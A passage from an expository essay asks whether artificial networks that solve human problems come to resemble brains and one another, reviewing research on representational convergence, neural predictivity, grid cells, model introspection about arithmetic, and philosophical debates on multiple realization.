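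The two networks were very different internally. The bred network built the skull from meaningful parts and used a single mechanism for each regularity, such as the symmetry between left and right. In the trained network, several disconnected mechanisms handled pieces of the same regularity, and mechanisms for unrelated features interfered with one another. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation and compare it to badly written software that repeats slightly different versions of the same instructions in many places. Changing individual connections produced much more sensible variations on the skull in the bred network than in the trained one.

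Kumar and colleagues note that their networks are tiny, that each draws only one image, and that the trained one had a single fixed target. A defender of the contravariance principle can add that drawing one skull is an easy problem, and that easy problems should have many solutions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large AI models also have fractured representations, which might make them worse at handling unfamiliar material and learning new things. If so, requiring human-level AI to do these things could rule out fractured designs, since people do keep learning. But a large enough model might pass those tests with a fractured representation that has more pieces.

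### Different tasks, one world

Two networks that learn different things can't be solving the same problem in the same way, but they may still represent the world similarly. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis," by Huh and colleagues, argues that networks do represent the world similarly, and increasingly so. Under this hypothesis, networks trained on photographs and networks trained on sentences are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind both. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall, because photographs and sentences are like shadows of that reality.

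One reason Huh and colleagues give is that fewer representations suit a longer list of tasks. They expect a representation that suits very many tasks to reflect the world behind the data, and they show mathematically how this could happen in an idealised case. Suppose cups appear in 5 per cent of scenes and saucers in 4 per cent. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.2 per cent of scenes. If they actually appear together in 2 per cent, that is ten times the chance rate. The researchers prove that a common type of training pushes a network to encode things so that the similarity of two codes equals the logarithm of this ratio, apart from a constant. If every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, the ratios are the same for pictures and sentences, so a network trained on either should end up with the same similarities.

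Real pictures and sentences share only some of their information. A photograph of a kitchen shows the colour of every cup, which a caption usually doesn't mention. But Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey that someone believes in freedom of speech. They expect representations to match only as far as the two sources share information. In a small test, more detailed captions made language models' representations more similar to those of vision models.

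Huh and colleagues measured alignment by comparing lists of neighbours. For a photograph of a cup, for example, a model's list might be the ten other photographs that it encodes most similarly. The score for two models is the share of their lists that they have in common, averaged over many photographs. Among 78 vision models with various designs and training data, those that could handle more kinds of visual task agreed with one another more than the weaker ones did. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues gave the first pictures from Wikipedia and the second their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

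The trend was clear, but the score between vision and language reached only 0.16 out of 1. If each list held ten neighbours, that would mean fewer than two in common. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether this is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with large differences left to explain.

The number is hard to interpret because it depends on the size of the collection. With ten-entry lists and 1,000 pictures, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance, so 0.16 would be well above chance. With only 100 pictures, they would score about 0.10 by chance. The measure also counts the eleventh-closest picture as a complete miss, which may make models look more different than they are. And it compares only near neighbours. Two models might both place mugs close to cups and vans close to lorries but differ completely in how far they place crockery from vehicles.

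Huh and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a simple connecting layer, and the combined network worked well. This shows that the second network can use what the first provides, but not that the two encode the same things, because the connecting layer only has to pass on the distinctions that the final task needs.

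Researchers don't agree on which measure to trust. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested how well measures track what networks do, and found that comparing tables of similarities works better than linear prediction. Yamins and Nayebi object that many of the networks in that test had random settings and performed badly. They predict the opposite result for networks that are all good at a hard task. Until this is settled, a claim that two models are converging is incomplete without the measure used.

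The work on identical behaviour is a more basic challenge. Kumar and colleagues question the belief that better performance brings better representations, and their two skull examples show that it doesn't always. The results of Braun and colleagues imply that the number of tasks can't fully explain convergence either, because a network can solve its tasks perfectly with almost any arrangement of internal points. Huh and colleagues partly anticipated this, so they also appeal to a preference for simple solutions in training. That preference may be real, but it comes from how people currently make networks, so it bears more on which minds people are likely to build than on which would count as human-level AI.

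Yamins and Nayebi distinguish the Platonic hypothesis from their own claim, contravariance. Contravariance is about two solutions to the same task, which they expect to align very closely, while the Platonic hypothesis is about solutions to different tasks in the same world, where they expect some alignment, but much less. They consider the hypothesis mostly an empirical observation so far, though they hope someone will prove a version of it. The 2026 experiment with the map of cities is consistent with this view, since networks that shared no task still came to share a representation once each had learned several tasks.

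Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that have to do well at many tasks. A program that predicts protein shapes and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may use shortcuts that reflect nothing deeper about reality. Human-level AGI has to handle many tasks by definition, but it could do so with many separate parts, each trained for one job. The argument doesn't imply that those parts would share a representation with each other or with the parts of another machine.

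## Do machines that match people work the way brains do?

Artificial networks may resemble one another because people build and train them in similar ways. A brain is a more independent comparison because no engineer designed it. If a network learns only to solve a human problem and comes to resemble the part of the brain that solves it, the problem may explain the resemblance. The best evidence of such resemblance comes from vision.

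### Predicting neurons without training on them

When a monkey or a person looks at a cup, signals pass through a series of brain areas. The first, V1, responds mainly to edges. V4 is about halfway along. The last, called inferior temporal cortex or IT, responds to objects in much the same way wherever they are and however large they look. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded activity at 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaque monkeys looked at 5,760 pictures for a tenth of a second each. The pictures showed objects such as chairs, faces and boats at many angles and sizes, against random backgrounds that gave no clue to the object.

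The researchers then showed the same pictures to nearly 6,000 small networks. They chose about a third of the networks at random, tuned a third to sort the pictures into eight categories, and tuned the rest to predict IT's responses. To compare a network with a recording site, they found the weighted sum of the network's outputs that best matched the site's responses to some of the pictures, then used that sum to predict its responses to the others.

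Networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting neural activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). The correlation was 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those tuned for recognition. The best networks tuned for recognition predicted IT activity as well as those tuned to predict it, even though no brain data had gone into their design.

Yamins and colleagues also built a larger, four-layer network and trained it on different objects and backgrounds from those in the test. It matched people at recognising the test objects. Some of a neuron's activity varies randomly even when the picture stays the same, and no model can predict that part. Of the rest, the network's top layer predicted 48.5 per cent in IT, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below best matched V4, predicting 51.7 per cent. So the order of the layers matched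 the order of the brain areas, although nobody had trained the network to do this.

One control is important for the narrowing claim. Yamins and colleagues considered an imaginary observer that always knows the category of every picture. It would be perfect at the task, but it predicted IT less well than the network did and predicted almost nothing in V4. They concluded that good performance and a layered design produce the match together, and that neither is enough alone. But like the theorems on alignment, the experiment covers only one family of designs, because all the networks were of a type loosely modelled on the visual system.

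Yamins and Nayebi list similar matches that researchers have since found in hearing, touch, movement, navigation and language. They also point out that networks trained to label photographs develop units in their early layers that respond to edges at particular angles, much as many neurons in V1 do.

### Would it be a coincidence?

Cao and Yamins argue that these predictions would be a wild coincidence if the networks didn't share important features with the brain. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. Their example is Watson and Crick's model of the structure of DNA, which implied a particular pattern of spots on an X-ray photograph. Most other structures would have produced a different pattern, so finding the predicted pattern was strong evidence for the model.

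The argument works only if success would be unlikely without the shared features, as the philosopher Colin Howson pointed out about the original version. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a network and IT share some important feature. If the network had a 90 per cent chance of predicting IT well with the feature and a 1 per cent chance without it, the researcher should be about 99 per cent confident that they share it after seeing the network succeed. If the chance without it were 50 per cent, the researcher should be only about 64 per cent confident.

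Cao and Yamins reply that these neurons' responses are hard to predict, citing the controls. Untrained networks, earlier models, the wrong layers of the trained network and even neurons from other brain areas all predicted them less well. This is good evidence that the match isn't trivial, and it rules out many simple accounts of what IT does.

But some of the match exists before training. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found that some common types of image network already had high neural alignment when their connections were still random. These networks couldn't recognise anything, so solving the problem can't explain that part of the match. It presumably comes from their layout, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, and from regularities in the pictures. The coincidence argument is therefore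 strongest for the improvement that training brings.

Good predictions are also evidence that the network and the brain preserve some of the same distinctions between pictures. They are weaker evidence that the two make those distinctions by the same steps.

### What happened when the networks got better

If hard problems force networks to become brain-like, better networks should predict brain activity better. For several years they did. But in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues reported that the trend had reversed. They compared 135 networks with recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys. The more accurately a network labelled the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories, the worse it tended to predict the neurons' responses.

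These recordings came from fewer than a hundred neurons, in areas chosen because they respond to faces, and each monkey saw only 14 pictures. Alone, they would be a weak basis for a general conclusion, but the researchers found the same pattern in three other sets of IT recordings from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests that compare models with brains.

A follow-up by Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, puts the turning point on Brain-Score at about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in IT. They then tested hundreds more networks on a version of ImageNet that people had also taken; 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, from 2023, predicted IT only about as well as a small 2019 network designed for phones.

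The networks may have found clues that people and monkeys don't use. Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of each picture that help to identify the object, then worked out which parts most affected each network's answer. More accurate networks relied on parts more like those that people marked, but only up to a point, after which the agreement fell. The most accurate networks often used backgrounds, textures or watermarks. For instance, a network might recognise a cup partly by the kitchen counter under it.

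This is a problem for the narrowing claim because human-level AI has to perform at least as well as people, and in these experiments the match with the brain was already declining at that level. A defender can reply that ImageNet differs from the problem that evolution solved. People don't have to guess which of a thousand labels someone attached to a photograph from the internet, and a watermark that helps with guessing the label doesn't help with picking up a real cup. Cao and Yamins say that systems should differ to the extent that their tasks differ, so the contravariance principle can be true despite these results.

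The reply is reasonable, but it could make the principle very hard to test. If defenders treat every mismatch as evidence that the tasks were different, no result can count against the principle. They would have to say in advance which task is close enough to the human one, then show that networks become more brain-like as they get better at it.

The 2023 experiment included another test that is harder to explain away. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to label photographs while also relying on the parts that people had marked. These networks predicted IT better than any of the others, and the extra training did not cost them accuracy. The type of network was therefore not the main obstacle. But it also means that networks can solve the same labelling problem about equally well while differing in how closely they resemble IT. (The improved match came from human data, so it isn't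 independent evidence that the problem forces a human solution.)

### Does scale bring them closer?

Linsley and colleagues mostly compared networks that other people had built, which differed in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks themselves so they could vary the design, size and training data separately. They measured how well each network predicted neurons in four visual areas and how closely its mistakes resembled those of primates. The maximum for both scores is 1, the best possible given the noise in the data.

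Their results fit two simple curves. If C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of ten trillion operations, then

neural match = 0.48 − 0.55 × C<sup>−0.16</sup>

behavioural match = 1 − 1.4 × C<sup>−0.06</sup>

| Training computation (operations) | Neural match | Behavioural match |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 0.48 | 1.00 |

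According to these curves, more computation would eventually make a network's mistakes just like a primate's, while its match with the neurons would stop at about half the possible score. The last row is an extrapolation far beyond anything the researchers trained, and halving the remaining gap in behaviour takes about 100,000 times as much computation. Still, the curves describe machines that behave more and more like people without becoming correspondingly more like brains inside.

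Different designs reached similar scores once they had enough data, but similar scores don't show that the networks resemble each other. Two students can each get 48 per cent in an exam by answering different questions correctly.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) found more support for the narrowing claim in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained versions of DINOv3, an image network that learns from pictures without labels, and compared them with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Larger versions always matched the scans better. The average correlation between actual brain activity and the activity predicted from the network was 0.096 for the smallest version and 0.107 for one with about 50 times as many adjustable connections. Size helped most in areas far from the eye's input, including parts of the prefrontal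 cortex, and least in V1 and V2, which are close to it.

These results don't necessarily contradict the others. Raugel and colleagues used human brain scans, which average over many thousands of neurons, and compared networks within one family. A small gain from a fiftyfold increase is also close to what Gokce and Schrimpf would call saturation. But it is still a gain, whereas Linsley and colleagues found a decline, so better networks don't always become less like brains.

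The type of picture mattered too. Raugel and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks on everyday photographs, satellite images or pictures of cells under a microscope. The networks trained on large numbers of everyday photographs matched people best. So networks resemble people partly because they were trained on the kinds of things people see.

The choice of species may also affect the result. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) compared the same small networks with humans and macaques. Similar networks best matched the early visual areas in both species, but the rankings for IT showed no detectable agreement between species. Differences between the pictures shown to the two species explain some of this disagreement. A larger network trained on richer data matched IT better, which is another reason to treat results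 from small networks as provisional.

Comparisons that use films can also mislead because any two signals that change gradually can appear related. Brain activity changes gradually, and so does a model's encoding of a film, since one moment looks and sounds much like the next. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) checks for this by shifting one recording in time, so that each moment of brain activity is paired with the wrong moment of the film. Both signals still change just as gradually, but any real correspondence between them is lost.

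The study found that vision and language models often, though not always, matched brain activity better than this check would predict. But larger models matched brain scans more closely only because of shared smoothness. Similarly, larger models of recordings from scalp electrodes were no closer to vision models than smaller ones were. All the film clips came from one television series, so more varied material might reveal a trend that these data can't. Even so, a match score that rises with model size is not enough to show that larger models are becoming more like brains.

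### The grid-cell dispute

Navigation offers a more specific test, because the brain's solution includes distinctive neurons called grid cells. As a rat crosses a floor, each grid cell fires at regularly spaced points that form a triangular pattern across the whole floor. One plausible use for these cells is path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own speed and direction, as a person might when crossing a dark room. If networks trained only on path integration also developed grid cells, that would be strong evidence that the problem requires them.

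*Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization* (2018) described networks that learned to track their position and developed grid-like units, along with others that responded near walls. The same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a larger network and found grid-like activity in about a quarter of the units in one layer. This activity appeared only when training randomly switched off some of the units, an early sign that the task alone might not be enough to produce it.

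In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs. Nearly 90 per cent learned to track their position, but only about 10 per cent of those developed activity that could count as grid-like, even though a network needed only one unit with such activity to qualify.

The researchers traced the difference to what the networks had to produce as output. This could be, for example, a pair of coordinates or the activity of simulated place cells, which are neurons that each respond to one location. Grid cells depended on a version of the place-cell output in which each simulated cell is active at its location and suppressed in a ring around it. These regions also had to be the right width. The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) quotes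 Fiete as saying that relaxing any of these requirements made grid cells much rarer, and that the networks usually solved the task without them.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore concluded that researchers had in effect built the grid cells in by choosing an output that would produce them. If so, the match is no better evidence than one engineers get by copying the human solution.

On the other side, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues had a theory of when grid cells should appear. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* used the mathematics of pattern formation, which also describes how spots and stripes can form. In their theory, the output with a suppressed ring favours regular patterns of a certain spacing. Requiring that units never have negative activity then favours triangles over other arrangements, such as squares. This requirement is biologically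 sensible, since a neuron can't have a negative firing rate. Their trained networks also predicted the activity of real neurons better than hand-designed models did.

In their reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher and colleagues argued that grid cells appeared in the new experiments when, and only when, this theory predicted them. On this view, the number of failures among 11,000 networks is weak evidence of how robust grid cells are, because many of those networks did not meet the necessary conditions.

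In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered that the reply supported their point, since the conditions are separate from path integration. They also judged the theory suggestive rather than exact. They had already argued that the artificial grid units lacked some important properties of real grid cells, and that the special output might not be biologically plausible.

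Both sides' results imply that a network can track its position without grid cells. Sorscher and colleagues make a good case that the task does favour grid cells when combined with certain further conditions. The two sides still dispute whether those conditions are natural limits on a brain or choices researchers made for convenience. The limit on negative activity seems natural, but the special output needs more independent support.

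A defender of the narrowing claim could also argue that path integration is too easy a task. Real animals navigate with unreliable neurons and limited energy, and they use their maps for much more than tracking position. Models that must also encode position efficiently reproduce more of what real grid cells do. But most of these models produce grids of only one size, whereas animals have several, and getting several sizes seems to require a particular mathematical form of the efficiency condition. Here too, much of the narrowing may come from limits such as these.

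### Effort and arithmetic

People and machines can also be compared by which problems they find hard. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, and the amount they write is a rough measure of effort. In 2025 Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared that amount with how long people took on seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic, logic and puzzles about visual patterns. The model wrote more on problems that took people longer. This held within each kind of problem and between kinds. Arithmetic was among the easiest kinds, and the visual puzzles were the hardest.

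The similarity is real, and nobody had trained the model to match people's response times, but many different methods would produce it. Adding twenty numbers takes longer than adding two, whether one uses an abacus, a pencil or a computer program that adds one number at a time. The similarity in effort may therefore come from the structure of the problems rather than a shared method. The model had also learned from a great deal of human writing, in which people usually explain hard problems at greater length.

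The evidence would be stronger if people and models shared difficulties that the problem doesn't explain. For example, if both were slow at the same sums for no mathematical reason, they might well be using similar methods.

Looking inside a model is more informative. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, adds 36 and 59. They identified groups of internal features that affected the answer and tested their effects by changing their activity. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the total, and the other worked out its last digit exactly from the final digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9.

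Combining the two paths gives the answer. Suppose the rough path narrows the total to between 88 and 97, and the other path finds that the last digit is 5. The total must then be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. This resembles the scheme McCracken and colleagues found in networks that add on a clock face.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the total, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method would also give 95, but the researchers had seen a different procedure inside the model. The model had presumably learned to add by practising on examples during training, and to explain addition from people's explanations. So a machine can solve a human problem and convincingly describe the human method while using a different one.

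People can also be wrong about their own methods. Someone adding 36 and 59 in their head might well estimate the total and check the last digit, then describe carrying the 1 because they learned that at school. The experiment shows that the model doesn't use the schoolbook method for this sum, but we would need similar evidence about people to know whether the model's method differs from the brain's.

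### From prediction to mechanism

Suppose a neuron in IT responds to the handle of a cup, and a unit in a network responds to kitchen counters. If most photographs of cups come from kitchens, the unit will predict the neuron quite well, even on new photographs of the same kind. The prediction will fail only on pictures such as a cup on a lawn or an empty counter. To detect the difference, an experimenter has to choose pictures in which the two features appear separately, or change something inside the system and see what happens.

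Networks that predict only part of a neuron's response can differ even more. Suppose another neuron responds equally to handles and to hollowness, and these features are unrelated in the test pictures. If one network detects only handles and another detects only hollowness, each predicts half of the variation in the neuron's response, but they share no features. Many of the best scores in this field are around half, so networks with equal scores could differ this much.

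Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, found that very different networks can predict brain activity about equally well. They compared 47 image and video models with brain scans of ten people who had watched more than a thousand short videos. Among the best were models trained to predict missing parts of videos, match pictures with captions, or work out the three-dimensional layout of a scene, and several of these were effectively tied for most brain areas. When the researchers used weighted sums to make the predictions, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

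They then applied a stricter test, based on how similar each visual area is to all the others. V1, for example, has more in common with V2 than with areas that respond to whole objects, and these patterns of similarity were very consistent from person to person. A model of V1 should have the same pattern, so it should predict V2 fairly well and the object areas less well. Every model matched these patterns less closely than human brains matched one another, and some of the highest-scoring models did particularly badly. A model that predicts every area about equally well may be useful for forecasting brain activity, but it isn't a good account of what any one area does.

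Höfling and colleagues suggest that brains and networks may share general features suited to the statistics of natural scenes, but use different computations to solve particular tasks. This would explain why the match is well above chance but far from perfect. It also fits the finding that networks partly match brains even before training. It is still a conjecture as an explanation for the whole field's results, and their test used brain scans rather than recordings of individual neurons. If it holds, it would give some support to the claim that solving the same problems narrows what systems represent, but much less support to the claim that it narrows how they use those representations.

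Another way to check these methods is to apply them where the right answer is known. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) used each of 20 vision models in turn to generate artificial answers to a test in which people choose the odd one out of three objects. It then fitted all 20 models to each set of answers to see which matched best. Even with millions of answers, the model that had generated them came first less than 80 per cent of the time, because the fitting was flexible enough for other models to match the answers better.

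Stricter fitting would help with this, though it can also reject good models for unimportant reasons, such as having the right features in a different mixture. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) instead tests whether a brain-like part makes a system behave more like a person. The researchers trained classifiers on top of models of successive visual areas. The classifier built on the V2 model coped best with unusual pictures and made the most human-like choices. This links a brain-like part to human-like behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour requires such a part.

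Even the order of the layers, perhaps the most impressive part of the original finding, may be less informative than it looked. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict human brain scans of visual areas V1 to V4. One network had a single chain of layers for all the areas, and its later layers came to match later areas. Another had a separate branch for each area, and it also predicted the scans accurately, but without arranging the areas in that order.

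## Can very different brains support the same abilities?

The living brains in these comparisons belonged to monkeys and people, who are close relatives. Crows and octopuses are also clever, but their brains look quite different. If a crow's brain and an ape's solve the same problem in different ways, the problem has more than one kind of solution. Philosophers call it multiple realization when physically or computationally different systems produce the same mental ability. They have argued about it since the 1960s, mostly to settle whether mental states are simply brain states, but their arguments also bear on how many kinds of mind could work.

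### Hunger, pain and money

The best-known argument for multiple realization comes from Hilary Putnam's *The Nature of Mental States* (1967). Putnam argued against the theory that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. If the theory is right, every creature in pain must be in that state, whether it is a mammal, a reptile, an octopus or an extraterrestrial, and no creature incapable of pain could be in it. Defenders of the theory also meant it to cover every mental state, so it would be false if even one mental state had different physical bases in different species. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that such a state exists. Hunger, for example, might well have a different physical basis in an octopus and a mammal.

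He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, defined by its causes and effects. A full description would give the probability of each next state and each action for every combination of current state and sensory input. Putnam's reason was that people recognise such states by behaviour. For example, we wouldn't call an animal thirsty unless it tended to look for water and stop looking once it had drunk. Animals that behave alike in this way probably have a roughly similar functional organisation, but their behaviour is much weaker evidence of similar physical details.

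This argument is a weaker objection to the narrowing claim than it may seem. Putnam's octopus and human have different machinery but share an organisation, and the interesting version of the narrowing claim is about procedures rather than machinery. Putnam's later view is a stronger objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he argued in 1988 that two systems can share a mental state while in different computational states. If so, the procedures could vary too.

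Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extended the argument to scientific laws. His example is Gresham's law in economics, usually summed up as "bad money drives out good". People have paid for things with strings of shell beads, banknotes and cheques, so a physical description that covered every payment would be an enormous list of unrelated alternatives. Fodor thought psychology might be similar. Nervous systems may reach the same psychological end by many neurological means, and computers might obey some of the same laws without neurons.

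Money is an unusually favourable example for Fodor's argument, though. Beads work as money because people accept them, so almost any durable object could serve. A brain has to find the cup by itself, and most physical objects can't. Fodor shows that a useful category can include physically unrelated things, but not that the category of minds does.

### When are two mechanisms different?

In 2000 the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro objected that people were too quick to see multiple realization. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour aren't different kinds of solution to removing corks. Neither are steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design, because both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork. In his view, only differences in the properties that contribute to an ability should count. By this standard, replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that responded identically wouldn't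 produce a new kind of mind. This standard is sensible for the narrowing claim, which would be plainly false if every change of material counted.

Shapiro then posed a dilemma about any two devices that seem to do the same job in different ways. If they share the properties that let them do it, they are really one kind of solution. If they don't, almost nothing is true of both except "numbingly dull" generalisations, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice, and science gains little by grouping them. This counts somewhat against Fodor, who wanted psychological laws that cover many kinds of brain. But it doesn't support the narrowing claim, because two mousetraps that share nothing except catching mice are two unrelated solutions to one problem, which is what an opponent of that claim is looking for.

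Shapiro's 2004 book, *The Mind Incarnate*, argues for what he calls the mental constraint thesis, that only a few kinds of brain could give rise to mental abilities like ours (quoted in Man Without Qualities' *Corkscrews and kites; vats and bodies*, 2007). As Elisabetta Sirgiovanni explains in a review of the book, Shapiro compares this thesis with multiple realizability, the view that many kinds of brain could support a human-like mind, by asking which predicts the evidence better. If only a few kinds could, we should be able to predict some of the brain's features from the mind's abilities, whereas if many could, we could infer little about the brain from those abilities.

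One of his examples is the orderly way mammals' brains map the senses. Neighbouring points on the retina send their signals to neighbouring points in the visual cortex. A plausible reason for any brain to do this is that it has to compare the light at neighbouring points to find the edge of a cup, and it would need much longer connections if those points were scattered across the cortex.

Another is myelin, the fatty insulation around many nerve fibres. Without it, the speed of a signal rises roughly with the square root of the fibre's diameter, so a bare fibre has to be about 100 times as wide, with 10,000 times the cross-sectional area, to carry signals ten times as fast. A squid has room for a few giant fibres that let it escape quickly, but a large brain doesn't have room for millions of them, so it needs insulation or something equivalent.

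Constraints like these apply to brains made of living cells. Signals travel far faster in a computer's wires than in any nerve fibre, so computers don't need myelin. Sirgiovanni reports that Shapiro is most interested in what is possible given the history of life on Earth, rather than in everything the laws of nature allow. Shapiro's thesis is therefore more informative about brains that could have evolved than about machines. He also pointed out that thirty years of AI research hadn't produced a machine that was psychologically like a person but physically different. That point was fair in 2004 but is much weaker now that language models can hold conversations and write programs.

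The mental constraint thesis also allows more than one kind of brain. Shapiro claims that there are "few" ways to realize a human-like mind, though *Multiple Realizability, Constraints, and Identity* (2013) presents the thesis as the claim that there is only one. Sirgiovanni says that Shapiro treats multiple realizability and mental constraint as two ends of a scale. If exactly three kinds of brain could produce a human-like mind, such minds would be both multiply realizable and tightly constrained.

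In *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* (2001), Alex Rosenberg replied that evolution makes different solutions to the same problem very likely. Natural selection favours a structure because of its effects, so it favours two structures equally if they have the same effects. If a problem has at least two good solutions and mutation can reach both, different lineages will eventually evolve different ones. Competition adds variety, because each animal's solution changes the problem its rivals face. Even heredity has several mechanisms. Most organisms use DNA, some viruses use RNA, and prions, the proteins that cause mad cow disease, pass on their shape without either. Rosenberg expected the mechanisms of thought to vary far more, because thought is more complex.

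The contravariance principle suggests the opposite, that harder problems have fewer solutions. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a different solution. If a mind needs 20 parts, and each part comes in two equally good versions, there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, different minds, but they all have the same plan. Rosenberg's argument also requires at least two good solutions for evolution to find, and Shapiro doubts that there are.

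### Coarse minds and fine brains

The number of solutions also depends on how finely one describes them. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) argue that Putnam's example is convincing only because he describes hunger coarsely and brains finely. Octopuses and people both have hunger if it is just whatever makes an animal look for food. A finer description would include which foods the animal looks for, how and when, and would put an octopus and a person in different mental states. Brains that differ in detail can also be similar in outline. Bechtel and Mundale say that most apparent cases of multiple realization disappear if one describes minds and brains equally finely.

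They also appeal to what neuroscientists do. Korbinian Brodmann, who mapped the human cortex in the early twentieth century, compared 55 species of mammal and gave matching areas the same numbers. Later researchers distinguished 32 visual areas in macaques, largely to understand human vision. Brain scans averaged over many people still show clear patterns, which would be surprising if each person's brain did the same task in its own way.

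But all of Brodmann's species inherited their cortex from a common ancestor, so their brains would resemble one another even if many other designs worked equally well. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a response to Bechtel and Mundale, therefore argues that the evidence should come from traits that evolved separately rather than from inherited similarities. The same problem arises when engineers copy a human method.

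Multiple realization can also remain when the brain and the ability are described in equal detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's work on differences that compensate for each other. A 2-by-6 rectangle and a 3-by-4 rectangle have the same area, although both sides differ. Similarly, two brains could differ in several ways whose effects cancel out, so even a very detailed description of the ability would be the same for both.

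### A stricter test

Shapiro later worked with another philosopher, Thomas Polger, on what should count as genuine multiple realization. They set out four conditions in the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017), using a digital and an analogue watch as an example. First, one way of classifying things must group the two together as watches. Second, another must separate them, as a jeweller repairing them would. Third, the features that separate them must be among those that make them both watches, which here means the way each keeps time. Fourth, the difference must be more than ordinary variation within a kind, so two analogue watches with minute hands of different lengths don't qualify.

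A well-known experiment on ferrets seems to fail this test. Researchers redirected the animals' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, and the ferrets could still see. However, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports, sceptics reply that these ferrets saw much less well than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. So the ability wasn't quite the same, and the mechanism wasn't entirely different. The change in anatomy is mild support for the narrowing claim, because tissue with a new problem came to resemble the tissue that usually solves it. (Both kinds of tissue are cortex and probably grow and learn in similar ways, so this says little about other materials.)

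In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Shapiro accept that single-lens eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects, which have many small units, perform the same function in relevantly different ways. They expect some mental abilities to be identical to particular brain processes and others to have several physical bases.

*Evidence and Modality* rejects imaginary minds as evidence, repeating an earlier remark that "stories about Commander Data are not data", a reference to the android in *Star Trek*. It argues that if there is no good evidence that multiple realization actually occurs, showing that it is possible should be harder, not easier. This demand for evidence is reasonable, but all the minds that evolution has produced are made of cells, so the lack of a natural example is weak evidence against a machine that works differently.

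Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, worries that the four conditions would exclude many cases in which a living system keeps working while its underlying mechanisms change. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe such a case in newts. A cross-section of a newt's kidney tubule normally contains eight to ten cells. If the newt has extra copies of its genome, its cells are larger and fewer of them form the tubule. When the cells are very large, a single cell bends around itself to form the same tube, which then depends on that cell's internal skeleton rather than on communication between several cells. The example shows that biology can reach the same result by different mechanisms even within a species, though the result here is a kidney tubule rather than a mind.

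### Crows and apes

Comparing birds with mammals is a better test than comparing mammals with each other. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago, and forebrains grew larger separately in the two lineages.

Some birds match apes on tests of planning. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get a reward from a device. They then blocked the device, offered each ape suitable and unsuitable tools, and sent it to another room to wait. The apes often took a suitable tool with them and brought it back an hour later, or even the next morning, when they could use it. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath gave ravens, which belong to the crow family, a similar test. The ravens chose a tool that would open a box, or a token they could exchange for food, up to 17 hours before they could use it.

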